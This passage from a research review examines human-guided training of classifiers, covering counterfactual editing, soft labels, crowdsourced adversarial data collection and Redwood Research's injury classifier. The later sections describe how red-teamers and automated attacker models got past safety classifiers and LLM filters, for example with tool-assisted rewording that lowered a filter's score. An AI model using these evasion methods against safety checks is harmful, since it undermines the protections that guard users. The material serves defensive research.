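Liu and Liu conclude that their method is "safe and explainable due to the inclusion of expert guidance". Overall accuracy is weak evidence that it is safe. At 92.03% accuracy, the network misclassifies about one fragment in twelve, and the result doesn't separate missed reaches from false alarms, so the gain in safety might be larger or smaller than the 6.1-point gain in accuracy.

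The experiments don't measure explainability. The closest evidence is a set of plots of the decision boundary for points in a plane, where readers can see that the expert-guided network recovers the right shapes, but such plots can't be drawn for data with sixty coordinates.

A later robot experiment doesn't settle the matter either. In *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same method to train a network on recordings of two people, then tested it with those two and three others. Each person inserted 12 blocks into the four sides of a container while a robot arm turned it to present the side that the person seemed to be reaching for. The average time for the whole task fell from 77.80 to 66.33 seconds. That average includes the three people who weren't in the recordings, which is encouraging.

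The saving was measured against a robot that waited for manual commands. It shows that predicting people's movements can help, but a network trained without the expert might have saved just as much. Liu and colleagues give no classification accuracy. They also left safety to a separate controller, which monitored distances in real time and moved the arm away from any protected part of the body that came within 0.35 metres. That seems sensible, because a person can then survive a misclassification, but it also means that the absence of collisions is not evidence of how well the classifier works.

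### Changes that a person can recognise

The smallest change that alters a classifier's answer often shows a person nothing about what the classifier relies on. To reveal this, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changes large enough for a person to notice and understand, ideally involving one concept at a time.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. A Clever Hans classifier relies on a spurious feature, and is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. In the method, a generative model edits a training image until the classifier (the student) changes its prediction. A teacher then sees the original and edited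 images side by side and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.

Suppose the student is trained to recognise blond hair on photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. It may have learned to detect women instead. When the generator edits a photograph of a blond woman so that the student will classify it as "not blond", the result may be a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond and labels the image "blond". The image is then added to the training data, which had few blond men. After the student is retrained, the process repeats with new edits.

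In the terms of adversarial training, the blond man is a true adversary, because the student's answer changed and the correct label didn't. Bender and colleagues call him a false counterfactual. In their main description, the method also adds edits that did change the class, with the new label. In their step-by-step listing and on the screen for human teachers, it keeps only the edits whose original label still applies. That version copies the original label to each edit after somebody checks that it is still correct.

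The method also partly addresses the case of the left-handed worker, whom a search for the nearest change might never reach. An edit can swap a whole feature, so it can produce an example from a group that is missing from the training data. Bender and colleagues tested this by making the spurious correlation perfect, which left no examples of the rare combinations. Their method still worked on both datasets they tried, while two rival methods can't run in that situation. The generator must be able to produce the missing combination, which seems more likely for a face than for an unusual industrial accident.

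### Results with an ideal teacher

Bender and colleagues scored each classifier by its average accuracy over four groups: each of two classes, with and without the spurious feature. A classifier that follows only the spurious feature is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two, so it scores 50% however well it does on the original data. Their five datasets included "Square", in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the background brightness is spurious; "Smiling", in which a copyright tag tends to appear on smiling faces; "Blond", the hair task; and Camelyon17, which contains tissue samples in which the hospital's equipment is correlated with the diagnosis.

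The fifth dataset comes from an industrial test of whether chemicals harm the developing ovaries of rats. The test requires counting follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, and separating those at the "primordial" stage from those that are "growing". The stages differ in the layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell, but growing follicles also tend to be bigger. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show big growing ones. A classifier that used only size would be right on 82% of the images but wrong on every big primordial follicle and every small growing one.

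| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Extra generated images, no teacher | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Best rival correction method | 78.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

The third row shows the best result on each dataset from four rival methods, which use labels that identify each image's group. The new method beat all of them on four datasets and lost on Camelyon17. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) proposes measuring such improvements as the share of the original error removed. By that measure, the new method removed 89% of the error on Square (the most artificial task), 53% on follicles and 23% on blond hair.

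Most of these results come from an "oracle" teacher, another neural network that Bender and colleagues trained on additional data without the artificial spurious correlation. They say their method was at a disadvantage because its rivals received perfect group labels, but the oracle was a considerable advantage too. Anyone with the data to train an oracle could use it to train the classifier. The results are better understood as an estimate of what a near-perfect expert could pass on through this loop. Bender and colleagues report a human teacher only for the Square images, so the follicle result doesn't show what a biologist would have achieved.

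The results depended on the generator as much as on the teacher. When Bender and colleagues replaced their generator with each of three older ones, none improved the Camelyon17 classifier, and two made it worse. One older generator did nearly as well as theirs on Smiling (79.4 against 79.6) but gave no improvement on Square. They suggest that older generators sometimes fail to find an edit, favour changes to small areas, or keep finding the same edit.

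Guidance also helped less when the classifier was pretrained, though it still raised scores. On Camelyon17, a small network trained from scratch gained 23.4 points and reached 78.7. Classifiers using features from UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, gained 4.6 points when only the last layer was trainable and 2.7 points when the whole model was. They started higher than the small network, at 70.6 and 67.9 respectively, but ended lower.

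### Separating guidance from extra data

Any method that adds images might help simply by adding images. Bender and colleagues tested this by swapping the teacher while keeping the rest of the loop. They used the Square dataset with a moderate correlation of 0.6 and ran a single round. There were four teachers:

- the oracle network;
- a human, who saw each pair of images and could accept or discard the edited one;
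- a program with a mask marking the part of the image that matters, which accepted or discarded an edit according to how much of the change fell inside it;
- a random teacher, which accepted or discarded each edit with equal probability.

The first three teachers all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced it to chance, so on this dataset the edited images were evidently harmful without knowledge of which ones to keep.

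This experiment comes closer than any of Liu and Liu's comparisons to isolating the value of a checked label, but how close depends on what accepting an image means. If accepted images always keep their original label, as in the step-by-step listing, the random teacher simply copies the labels of a random half of the images. Random selection doesn't change the proportion of wrong labels, so copying all of them would presumably have failed too. If rejected images instead enter the training data with the new label, as in the main description, half of all the labels are arbitrary, and the experiment shows only that a classifier can't learn from such labels.

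Even on the first reading, the result may not carry over to stronger correlations. At a correlation of 0.96, the original Square classifier scored 51.1%, so it must have relied almost entirely on the background. Most edits that changed its answer would have changed only the background, and copying their labels would have been right. Unchecked copying could therefore have worked quite well in the first round and become harmful later, as the classifier began to use the correct feature. Including a teacher that accepts everything would have tested this with little effort.

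In a different control, shown in the second row of the results table, the same generative model altered images without searching for the classifier's weak points and without a teacher. This added 11.8 points on Smiling, 3.8 on Square, and nothing on the other three. More than a third of the method's 28-point gain on Smiling was therefore available without any guidance, but none of its gain on follicles was.

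These results don't show that the teacher has to be human, since the mask also worked, and it is a rule that someone writes down once. The classifier needed information that its training data didn't contain, and a person is one source of it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that interactive learning is needed when the training data alone can't settle a question, as with a spurious feature that nobody has annotated. No mask or oracle is available in such a case, because nobody has yet realised what the problem is.

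Real experts are less reliable than an oracle that is always right, but more reliable than a teacher that answers at random. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method, argues that it should tolerate a teacher's mistakes about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. That is plausible if the mistakes are scattered. But a biologist who, like the classifier, tends to judge follicles by size would repeat the same mistake, and training on that feedback would strengthen the classifier's reliance on this spurious feature. An experiment with teachers who are wrong 10% or 20% of the time, first at random and then systematically, would be more informative than testing either extreme.

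Bender and colleagues select the best version of the student by "feedback accuracy", the share of edits on validation images in which the class-defining feature really changed, according to the teacher. They don't rely on ordinary accuracy because validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, so a classifier that uses the correlation can still score well. High feedback accuracy means that the classifier changes its answer because the class-defining feature changed, at least on the edits that the generator finds. It doesn't measure whether a user understands the classifier any better.

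An expert in this loop still has to judge images one by one, potentially thousands. The 2026 work on foundation models reduces this by finding separate directions in a model's internal features, such as one for hair colour and one for make-up, so that the expert makes one decision per direction. If a classifier depends on ten directions, the expert answers ten questions and a program applies the answers to every image. This works only if each direction means the same thing throughout the data. If "bigger follicle" sometimes also means "more cell layers", a single answer about it will be wrong for some images.

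### Drawing the direction in which the class should change

Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations*, built an interface that plots data points in a plane along with the classifier's current boundary. The user can pause training, select a point and draw an arrow from it towards the region where its class should change. This requires no new data points, so it is useful when recording or generating more examples is impossible.

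Training then penalises the classifier for disagreeing with the arrows. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of one of the two classes, and let y be 1 for points of that class and 0 for the others. For an arrow d drawn from the point x, the extra loss is

$$L_d=\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\big|(2y_i-1)\,s_i+1\big|,\qquad s_i=\tanh\big(20\;d_i\cdot\nabla f(x_i)\big)$$

Here N_d is the number of points with arrows. The product d·∇f is the slope of the predicted probability along the arrow, and the steep tanh function maps it to nearly +1 if the probability rises and nearly −1 if it falls. Suppose the robot's user draws an arrow from the assembling movement at 0.55 towards higher numbers. If the probability of "assembling" falls in that direction, s is near −1 and the loss is near 0. If it rises, the loss is near 2. The total loss adds this penalty to the usual one for wrong labels.

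An arrow contains less information than a label at a well-chosen point. It fixes the slope at the point 0.55 but not the distance to the boundary, so a classifier that changes its answer at 0.57 and one that changes it at 0.65 can both have zero penalty. An arrow also can't tell a classifier that a change should make no difference, as one would want for left and right hands. And because tanh is almost flat away from zero, the penalty does very little to correct a slope that is steeply wrong. A gentler function would fix this.

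Erskine and colleagues demonstrate the screen on an artificial task with nine training points and compare accuracy with and without arrows. They report no user study and no results across several tasks, so the work is a proposal with a working program. They suggest extending the method to film reviews by treating the difference between a review and a version rewritten to express the opposite opinion as an arrow. Nobody can draw an arrow by hand in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the person would still have to write the second review.

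Geißler, Krupp and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in a user study, reported in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*. Their interface plots a network's internal features in two dimensions, with each training example as a coloured dot, and users drag dots or whole classes to where they think they belong. An added loss term pulls the network towards the new arrangement. Fourteen participants each did this at four points during training. The best runs scored 87.3% on small photographs, 1.6 points above unguided training, and 75% on a set of activity recordings from wearable sensors, 2.2 points above it. The worst runs also beat unguided training.

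It's unclear how much human knowledge the participants contributed. Their most common strategies were to tighten each class into a compact cluster and to move the clusters apart. A program that knows the labels could do both, but Geißler and colleagues didn't compare the participants with one. The participants also saw their validation accuracy after each round, and the reported results use the same validation data. Geißler and colleagues did ask participants whether they understood the picture of their model or its weaknesses. The answers were split and tended to depend on whether the person had managed to improve the accuracy. One participant said the model was "not so much a black box anymore", while others couldn't tell whether their changes had any effect.

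### Training on people's disagreement

All of these methods expect one correct answer per question. Near a boundary, people often disagree, and the disagreement may itself be worth learning. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements from crowdworkers on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image. They then trained networks to predict the whole spread of answers. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog, the target is 0.7 and 0.3, and the loss is

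$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{human}}(c\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(c\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over the classes c. A network that is 99% sure of "cat" has a loss of about 1.39 on this image, compared with 0.61 for one that answers 70% and 30%. With the single label "cat", the overconfident network would have a loss of only 0.01. The human labels therefore discourage extreme confidence on exactly those images that people find ambiguous.

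Average accuracy across eight types of network rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a deliberately different set of photographs, with zebras in place of horses and gazelles in place of deer. The gains were small but appeared for every network and every test set. The networks were also much less confident when they were wrong. For a safety classifier, this could matter more than a percentage point of accuracy, since a robot can stop its arm when the classifier's confidence is low.

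The evidence on attacks is weaker than the title suggests. With human labels, five of the eight networks became more accurate against an attack that takes a single step in the direction of higher loss, two became less accurate and one stayed the same. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 25%. An attack that takes many small steps reduced accuracy to 1% with human labels and 0% without them. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the loss grew more slowly with human labels under this attack, and infer that their networks take more effort to fool. But at 1% accuracy, a lower loss mostly means that the network is less sure of its wrong answers. Training on disagreement does not replace adversarial training, though developers can combine the two.

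Collecting many labels per image can also correct mistakes in the original label, which might explain some of the benefit. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They had 480 people relabel two sets of digit images, with about six people per image, and trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the full spread of answers. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority labels made almost no difference, while the full spread added between 0.9 and 4.9 points of accuracy.

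The second set is more relevant to adversarial training, because a program generated its images by blending two digits and a network labelled them. The human majority disagreed with the network's label on about a third of these images. Correcting the labels raised accuracy by 9.0 to 14.8 points where the annotators were unanimous, but by only 0.7 to 4.4 points where they disagreed, because there was often no clear majority to switch to. Using the spread of answers added another 4.0 to 7.1 points in both groups. For images that lie between classes, a model's label was a poor replacement for a person's, although a better labelling model might narrow the gap.

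Pavlovic and colleagues consider the main benefit to be calibration, meaning that the network's confidence matches how sure people are. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports a similar benefit on three datasets of text and images, where training on the spread of people's answers brought predictions 32% closer to the human distribution on average, with no loss of accuracy. On the digits, six labels per image were enough to clearly improve calibration, whereas the earlier work used 51. Peterson and colleagues also found that about 30% of their images accounted for most of the disagreement, so developers could collect several labels for those and one for the rest. The digit results come from small networks and simple images, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that they hold for medical images, which doctors would have to label.

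## Experiments in which people try to fool the classifier

In the experiments described so far, a program found the difficult inputs and people judged them. This approach suits images and recordings better than text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Language researchers have therefore often asked people to write the difficult inputs themselves. These attackers can write anything, so there is no distance limit ε and no earlier label to copy. Someone still has to confirm that the attacker's label is right.

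### Build, break and fix

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed a routine from computer security to train a classifier of offensive messages:

1. Build: the researchers trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using an existing set of labels.
2. Break: crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant anything that would be out of place in a friendly conversation with a stranger online. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point.
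3. Fix: the researchers trained a new classifier on the old data plus the successful attacks, and then invited workers to break that one.

Workers produced 1,000 successful attacks in each of three rounds. Their average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then to 1.6, so each new classifier was harder to fool. The attacks also became subtler. When a control group wrote offensive messages with no classifier to fool, 18.2% of the messages contained a word from a list of obscenities. In the third round of attacks only 1.2% did, and workers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

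On attacks set aside for testing, the final classifier scored 67.6 out of 100, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the control group's messages. The score, called F1, combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. This test favours the final classifier because its training data came from the same game. In a fourth round, the researchers changed the game so that workers wrote replies within a conversation. Workers found this easier again, and their average score rose to 2.89. In a conversation, a message that is harmless by itself can be offensive, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

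The effect on ordinary comments was mixed. On the original Wikipedia test, the share of offensive comments that the classifier missed fell from 18.5% before the attacks to 13.9% after three rounds, but the share of flagged comments that were harmless rose from 14.7% to 28.7%. One likely reason is that the attacks consisted only of offensive messages that looked safe, so the new data pushed the classifier toward flagging more messages. Developers of a safety classifier might accept this tradeoff, but they can make a similar one without collecting new data by lowering the score at which the classifier flags a message.

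Dinan and colleagues let the worker who wrote a message decide whether it was offensive. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, added an independent check. Their task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a passage and a claim and decides whether the claim is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the classifier accepted the claim.

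The writers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each received a passage and a target label, wrote a claim to fit them, and saw the classifier's probabilities after every attempt. Writers had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the classifier's label differed from the writer's, two other people labelled the claim, and a third broke any tie.

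| Round | Classifier disagreed with writer | Other people confirmed the error | Average tries | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3, all passages | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The gap between the two percentage columns shows why the check was necessary. Over the three rounds, other people confirmed only about half of the apparent successes. The rest were wrong or too unclear to use, like the false adversaries in automated adversarial training. The confirmed share fell from 62% in the first round to about 49% in the later rounds. This is expected because a better classifier makes fewer real errors, so when its label differs from the writer's, the mistake is more often the writer's.

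Adversarial data accounts for only part of the improvement from the first round to the second, because the researchers also replaced BERT, the language model behind the first classifier, with a stronger one called RoBERTa. The second and third rounds used the same type of model, and both included passages from Wikipedia. On those passages, confirmed errors fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, a smaller improvement.

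Nie and colleagues also replaced part of the ordinary training data with adversarial data, keeping the total size the same. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on first-round attacks and from 27.1% to 42.0% on third-round attacks, where guessing would get 33%. Its accuracy on two ordinary datasets changed by half a percentage point or less. On a set of stress tests, adversarial data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but made almost no difference on negation, spelling errors or misleading word overlap. About a third of the attacks in the first two rounds had involved numbers, so the classifier seems to have improved mainly on the kinds of problem that attackers had concentrated on.

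### A randomised comparison

Writers who choose to attack a model may differ from writers who don't, and their passages may differ too. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed these differences by assigning workers at random to three groups and giving every group the same pool of passages. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool. Of the 984 workers who took part, 741 wrote questions. The project cost about $50,000, took seven months including pilot studies, and produced more than 150,000 questions.

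The task was question answering, in which a model marks the words in a short passage that answer a question. This isn't classification, because the possible answers differ from passage to passage, so the results apply to classifiers only by analogy.

Every worker earned $0.75 for five questions about a passage, and attackers earned another $0.15 for each question that the model got wrong. If two of an attacker's five questions fooled the model, the researchers put those two in one training set, two of the five chosen at random in a second, and two ordinary questions about the same passage in a third. The three sets therefore had the same size and covered the same passages. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the sets for the group that attacked BERT.

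| Test | Ordinary questions | Random sample of attackers' questions | Successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks on RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Earlier attacks on BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP (also collected adversarially) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| NewsQA (news) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
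| SearchQA (web search) | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |

Training on adversarial data improved results on other adversarial tests but usually worsened them elsewhere. The last five rows come from a collection of 12 outside datasets. Across all 12, training on successful attacks was worse than training on ordinary questions on 11 datasets, and the median loss was about 6 points. Training on a random sample of the attackers' questions was worse on 9, but the median loss was only about 1.5 points. Losses were larger for BERT, often above 10 points, though its results also varied a lot from run to run.

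The model learned less from successful attacks alone than from a mixture of successes and failures, partly because selecting successes distorts the data. BERT was apparently good at questions about dates, so attackers learned to avoid them, and those they did write seldom fooled it. In comparable samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the attackers' questions and 50 of the successful attacks.

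Wrong official answers could be another reason, because a question with a wrong official answer looks like a successful attack whenever the model answers it correctly. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded everything by writers with too many errors. Some questions with wrong answers probably remained, and selecting successful attacks would have concentrated them. The study can't separate this effect from the distortion. Adding 23,100 existing questions to the training data reduced the harm on some datasets. On the biomedical questions, the mixture with a random sample of attackers' questions even scored higher (45.7 against 43.1).

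### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues kept their models fixed, so attackers could exploit the same weaknesses throughout. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested what happens when the model keeps changing. They ran 20 rounds of about a day each, using a two-label version of natural language inference and only ten paragraphs. One group of crowdworkers attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Another attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote claims with no model. Each group wrote 11,000 claims, and at least three other workers checked each claim.

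The test consisted of about 980 claims that researchers wrote without trying to fool any particular model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off while the adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing target reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with an average of 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter's accuracy was about 79%.

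Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Since adding ordinary data had almost stopped helping, spending the same money on twice as much of it would probably not have closed the gap. The adversarial examples were also longer and more varied, and contained fewer clues that gave away the label. A model that saw only the claims, without the paragraphs, correctly guessed 75.4% of the labels in the ordinary data but 69.7% in the data from the changing target.

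Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the randomised study comes from how the models were tested. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new claims about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside datasets, training on any of the three kinds of data left accuracy about the same as before the 20 rounds. Neither study therefore found a general benefit outside the setting where people had written the attacks.

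Several conditions may explain why the longer study found no harm. Its model had already been trained on several large ordinary datasets, and such training also reduced the harm in some of the question-answering experiments. Every label was checked, so fewer wrong ones would have reached the training data. The number of rounds may also have mattered, because attackers had to find new tricks as old ones stopped working, but no experiment varied these conditions one at a time.

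With almost 700 checked attacks per paragraph, workers could cover much of what might go wrong. Similar coverage might be possible for a classifier for one assembly bench, but it would not be possible for a filter for everything people type into a chatbot.

### The injury classifier

An accuracy of 84.4% would be far too low where a single mistake can be a disaster. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a classifier that would almost never miss. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, they had a language model add a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction, and the classifier had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury. They counted anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise as an injury, including illness and death.

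After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of stories, the researchers attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed that it contained an injury and the classifier gave this a probability below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted as harmless. This added 12,514 examples.
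3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so a later classifier couldn't do better just by having more data. Human labellers then marked 46% of the hand-written attacks and 62% of the tool-assisted ones as injurious, although the contractors had submitted them all as injuries. The labellers marked 21% of the paraphrases as injurious.

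If the researchers had labelled every paraphrase "injurious" without checking, almost four fifths of those labels would have been wrong. Paraphrasing wouldn't have caused all of these errors, since many of the original attacks weren't injurious either. But keeping only the versions that the classifier labelled harmless also favoured those that really were harmless. The same mechanism makes copied labels risky near a decision boundary, and here people caught the errors. The labellers also found these cases hard, disagreeing on 10.2% of the attacks in the test data, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets.

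The main result was the time that contractors needed for each successful attack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per success, without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| Minutes per success, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
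| Harmless ordinary snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training only about doubled the time an attack took. The tool cancelled most of that gain, because a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes against the final classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes needed without it against the first. At the contractors' rates, a tool-assisted attack on the first classifier cost about $8, so doubling the time would raise the price to about $16. Finding one failure by labelling random snippets would have cost about $10,000.

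On ordinary snippets, the classifiers missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries at every stage, too few to show whether adversarial training helped or hurt. The first classifier missed so few because the researchers had set it to reject anything with an injury probability above roughly 0.2%, which also made it reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. A story generator can tolerate this because it can try another sentence, and raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. The same error rate would make a robot useless, because it would stop for a quarter of all harmless movements.

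### Why the researchers changed their verdict

Redwood Research's later *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concluded that the classifier was not robust and that the original announcement had been too positive. A team member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

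One reason, according to the assessment, is that most of the contractors' attacks were borderline cases, such as a character mentioning that she had seen someone cut a throat the day before. The instructions encouraged such cases by requiring contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. Training on ambiguous injuries did not teach the classifier to catch every obvious injury.

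The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. Frequent small updates might have made the classifier resistant to each trick, so that the contractors had to look for others, as happened in the 20-round study.

The model was also small, with 304 million parameters, and it never properly learned the adversarial examples. With a threshold of 50% instead of about 0.2%, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation data, most of which were probably injurious. Its better performance against attacks therefore came from small changes in very low scores.

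Redwood Research suspects that many of these changes had little to do with injuries. The classifier may have become more likely to flag the odd wording that the tool tended to produce, which would be a spurious feature created by the defence itself. Relying on that wording would make the classifier look more robust against the same tool but wouldn't help it detect an injury described in normal prose. The ordinary test can't confirm this, because the classifier made too few errors on it to show any improvement.

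These explanations are informed guesses, and Redwood Research tested none of them separately. It therefore regards the outcome as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve, rather than as proof that adversarial training fails. That seems fair, and it also means the results can't show how much the classifier would have gained from better attackers.

### Would experts attack better?

In these studies, people without special training found many errors, often within minutes, and retraining on their attacks made similar attacks harder. Crowdworkers were less reliable at judging whether their own attacks had succeeded, but other crowdworkers could correct much of this when the examples were in everyday language. A linguist examined 1,500 confirmed examples from Nie and colleagues and found that only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

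That figure is weak evidence about subjects in which most people don't know the right answer. Three crowdworkers can judge whether a goose ran onto a rugby field, but they might agree on a wrong drug dose. In such subjects, they would struggle to write valid attacks and to check them. None of the experiments above compares domain experts with crowdworkers as attackers.

In the injury project, Ziegler and colleagues found that members of their own team could write more blatant failures than the contractors, partly because they used different strategies. This is only weak evidence about what experts add, because the researchers were experts on the classifier, not on injuries. They were also looking for blatant cases, while the contractors were trying to lower a score, and no one compared the two groups with the same instructions and the same amount of time.

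Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, recorded their own attempts to fool a question-answering model. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language technology. Working alone, they needed about 26 minutes per success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time and the group of three needed 73, partly because they disagreed about what would fool the model. Their solo success rate improved with practice, from none of their questions in the first session to 61% in the fourth.

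Crowdworkers in the study by Nie and colleagues needed about five minutes per confirmed error, but this doesn't show that experts are slower, because the tasks were different and the three linguists faced a newer model that its developers had already trained on synthetic attacks imitating human ones. The platform scored the model's answers by comparing their words with those in the linguists' answers, and in 10 of 100 cases it accepted an answer that the linguists considered wrong. For example, if the correct answer was "a sequel to" a certain film, the film's title alone could pass.

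The linguists fooled the model with all 4 of their questions about science and 5 of 7 about literature, but only 8 of 23 about sports. They attribute the difference partly to their familiarity with the subjects, and recommend experts for technical texts and crowdworkers for general ones. The advice is sensible, but it rests on few questions, and the linguists also found narrative passages easier to work with than lists of facts.

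A fair test could randomly assign nurses and laypeople to attack a classifier that screens medical advice. Both groups would have the same budget, so the nurses would write fewer attacks if their time cost more. Doctors who didn't know who had written each attack would check the labels, and the final evaluation would use real questions from patients. If the nurses' attacks produced a better classifier on those questions, their knowledge would have been worth any extra cost per attack.

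### Attacks on newer models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are several generations behind the language models of 2026, and so is the model behind the injury classifier. The relative value of adversarial and ordinary data could have shifted in either direction. Stronger models make fewer obvious errors for crowdworkers to find, which may make experts more valuable. They may also learn more from each example, as Ziegler and colleagues expected of larger models. More recent studies mostly address related questions and don't settle this one.

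Automated attackers now do much of this work. *CHASE* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other in rounds. The attacker gets no templates and has to find its own ways to reword harmful requests. By the third round, the average success rate of attacks had fallen by 76%, with smaller gains in each successive round. Training on these rewordings also protected the defender against other kinds of attack. This is more encouraging than the narrow improvements in some of the human experiments. However, the comparison was with other automated attacks, so it doesn't show whether human attackers would have found something the program missed.

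People still supply some of the training examples. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) describes a detector of malicious prompts whose first training examples include attacks seen in real use and entries from crowdsourced hacking contests. A program then generates variations and retrains the detector in rounds. The researchers set aside a test set before the first round and kept it out of the loop. This is a good precaution against the problem Redwood Research suspected, because a detector that only recognises the program's style should improve little on examples from outside the loop.

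A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), who combines human-written and machine-written attacks, described the human-written ones as more nuanced and sophisticated. This is one person's judgement, and more nuanced attacks aren't necessarily better training data. In the randomised study, the attacks that had fooled the model were often the least useful for training.

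Checking whether an attack succeeded may be harder to automate than writing the attack, so people may still have to do the checking even when a program can write thousands of attacks overnight. *Adversarial NLI* had two or three people check each apparent success, while many current projects use a language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges on 100 harmful requests, across several kinds of attack and target models, and found them unreliable for measuring robustness. If a judge misclassifies a harmless response as harmful, the attack looks like a success and can enter the training data with the wrong label.

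## Experiments in which people correct a classifier's explanations

Liu and Liu claim that expert guidance makes a classifier explainable as well as safe. "Explainable" could mean that someone has recorded why each training example got its label, that the classifier relies on the same features an expert would, or that people can predict how the classifier will respond to a new input.

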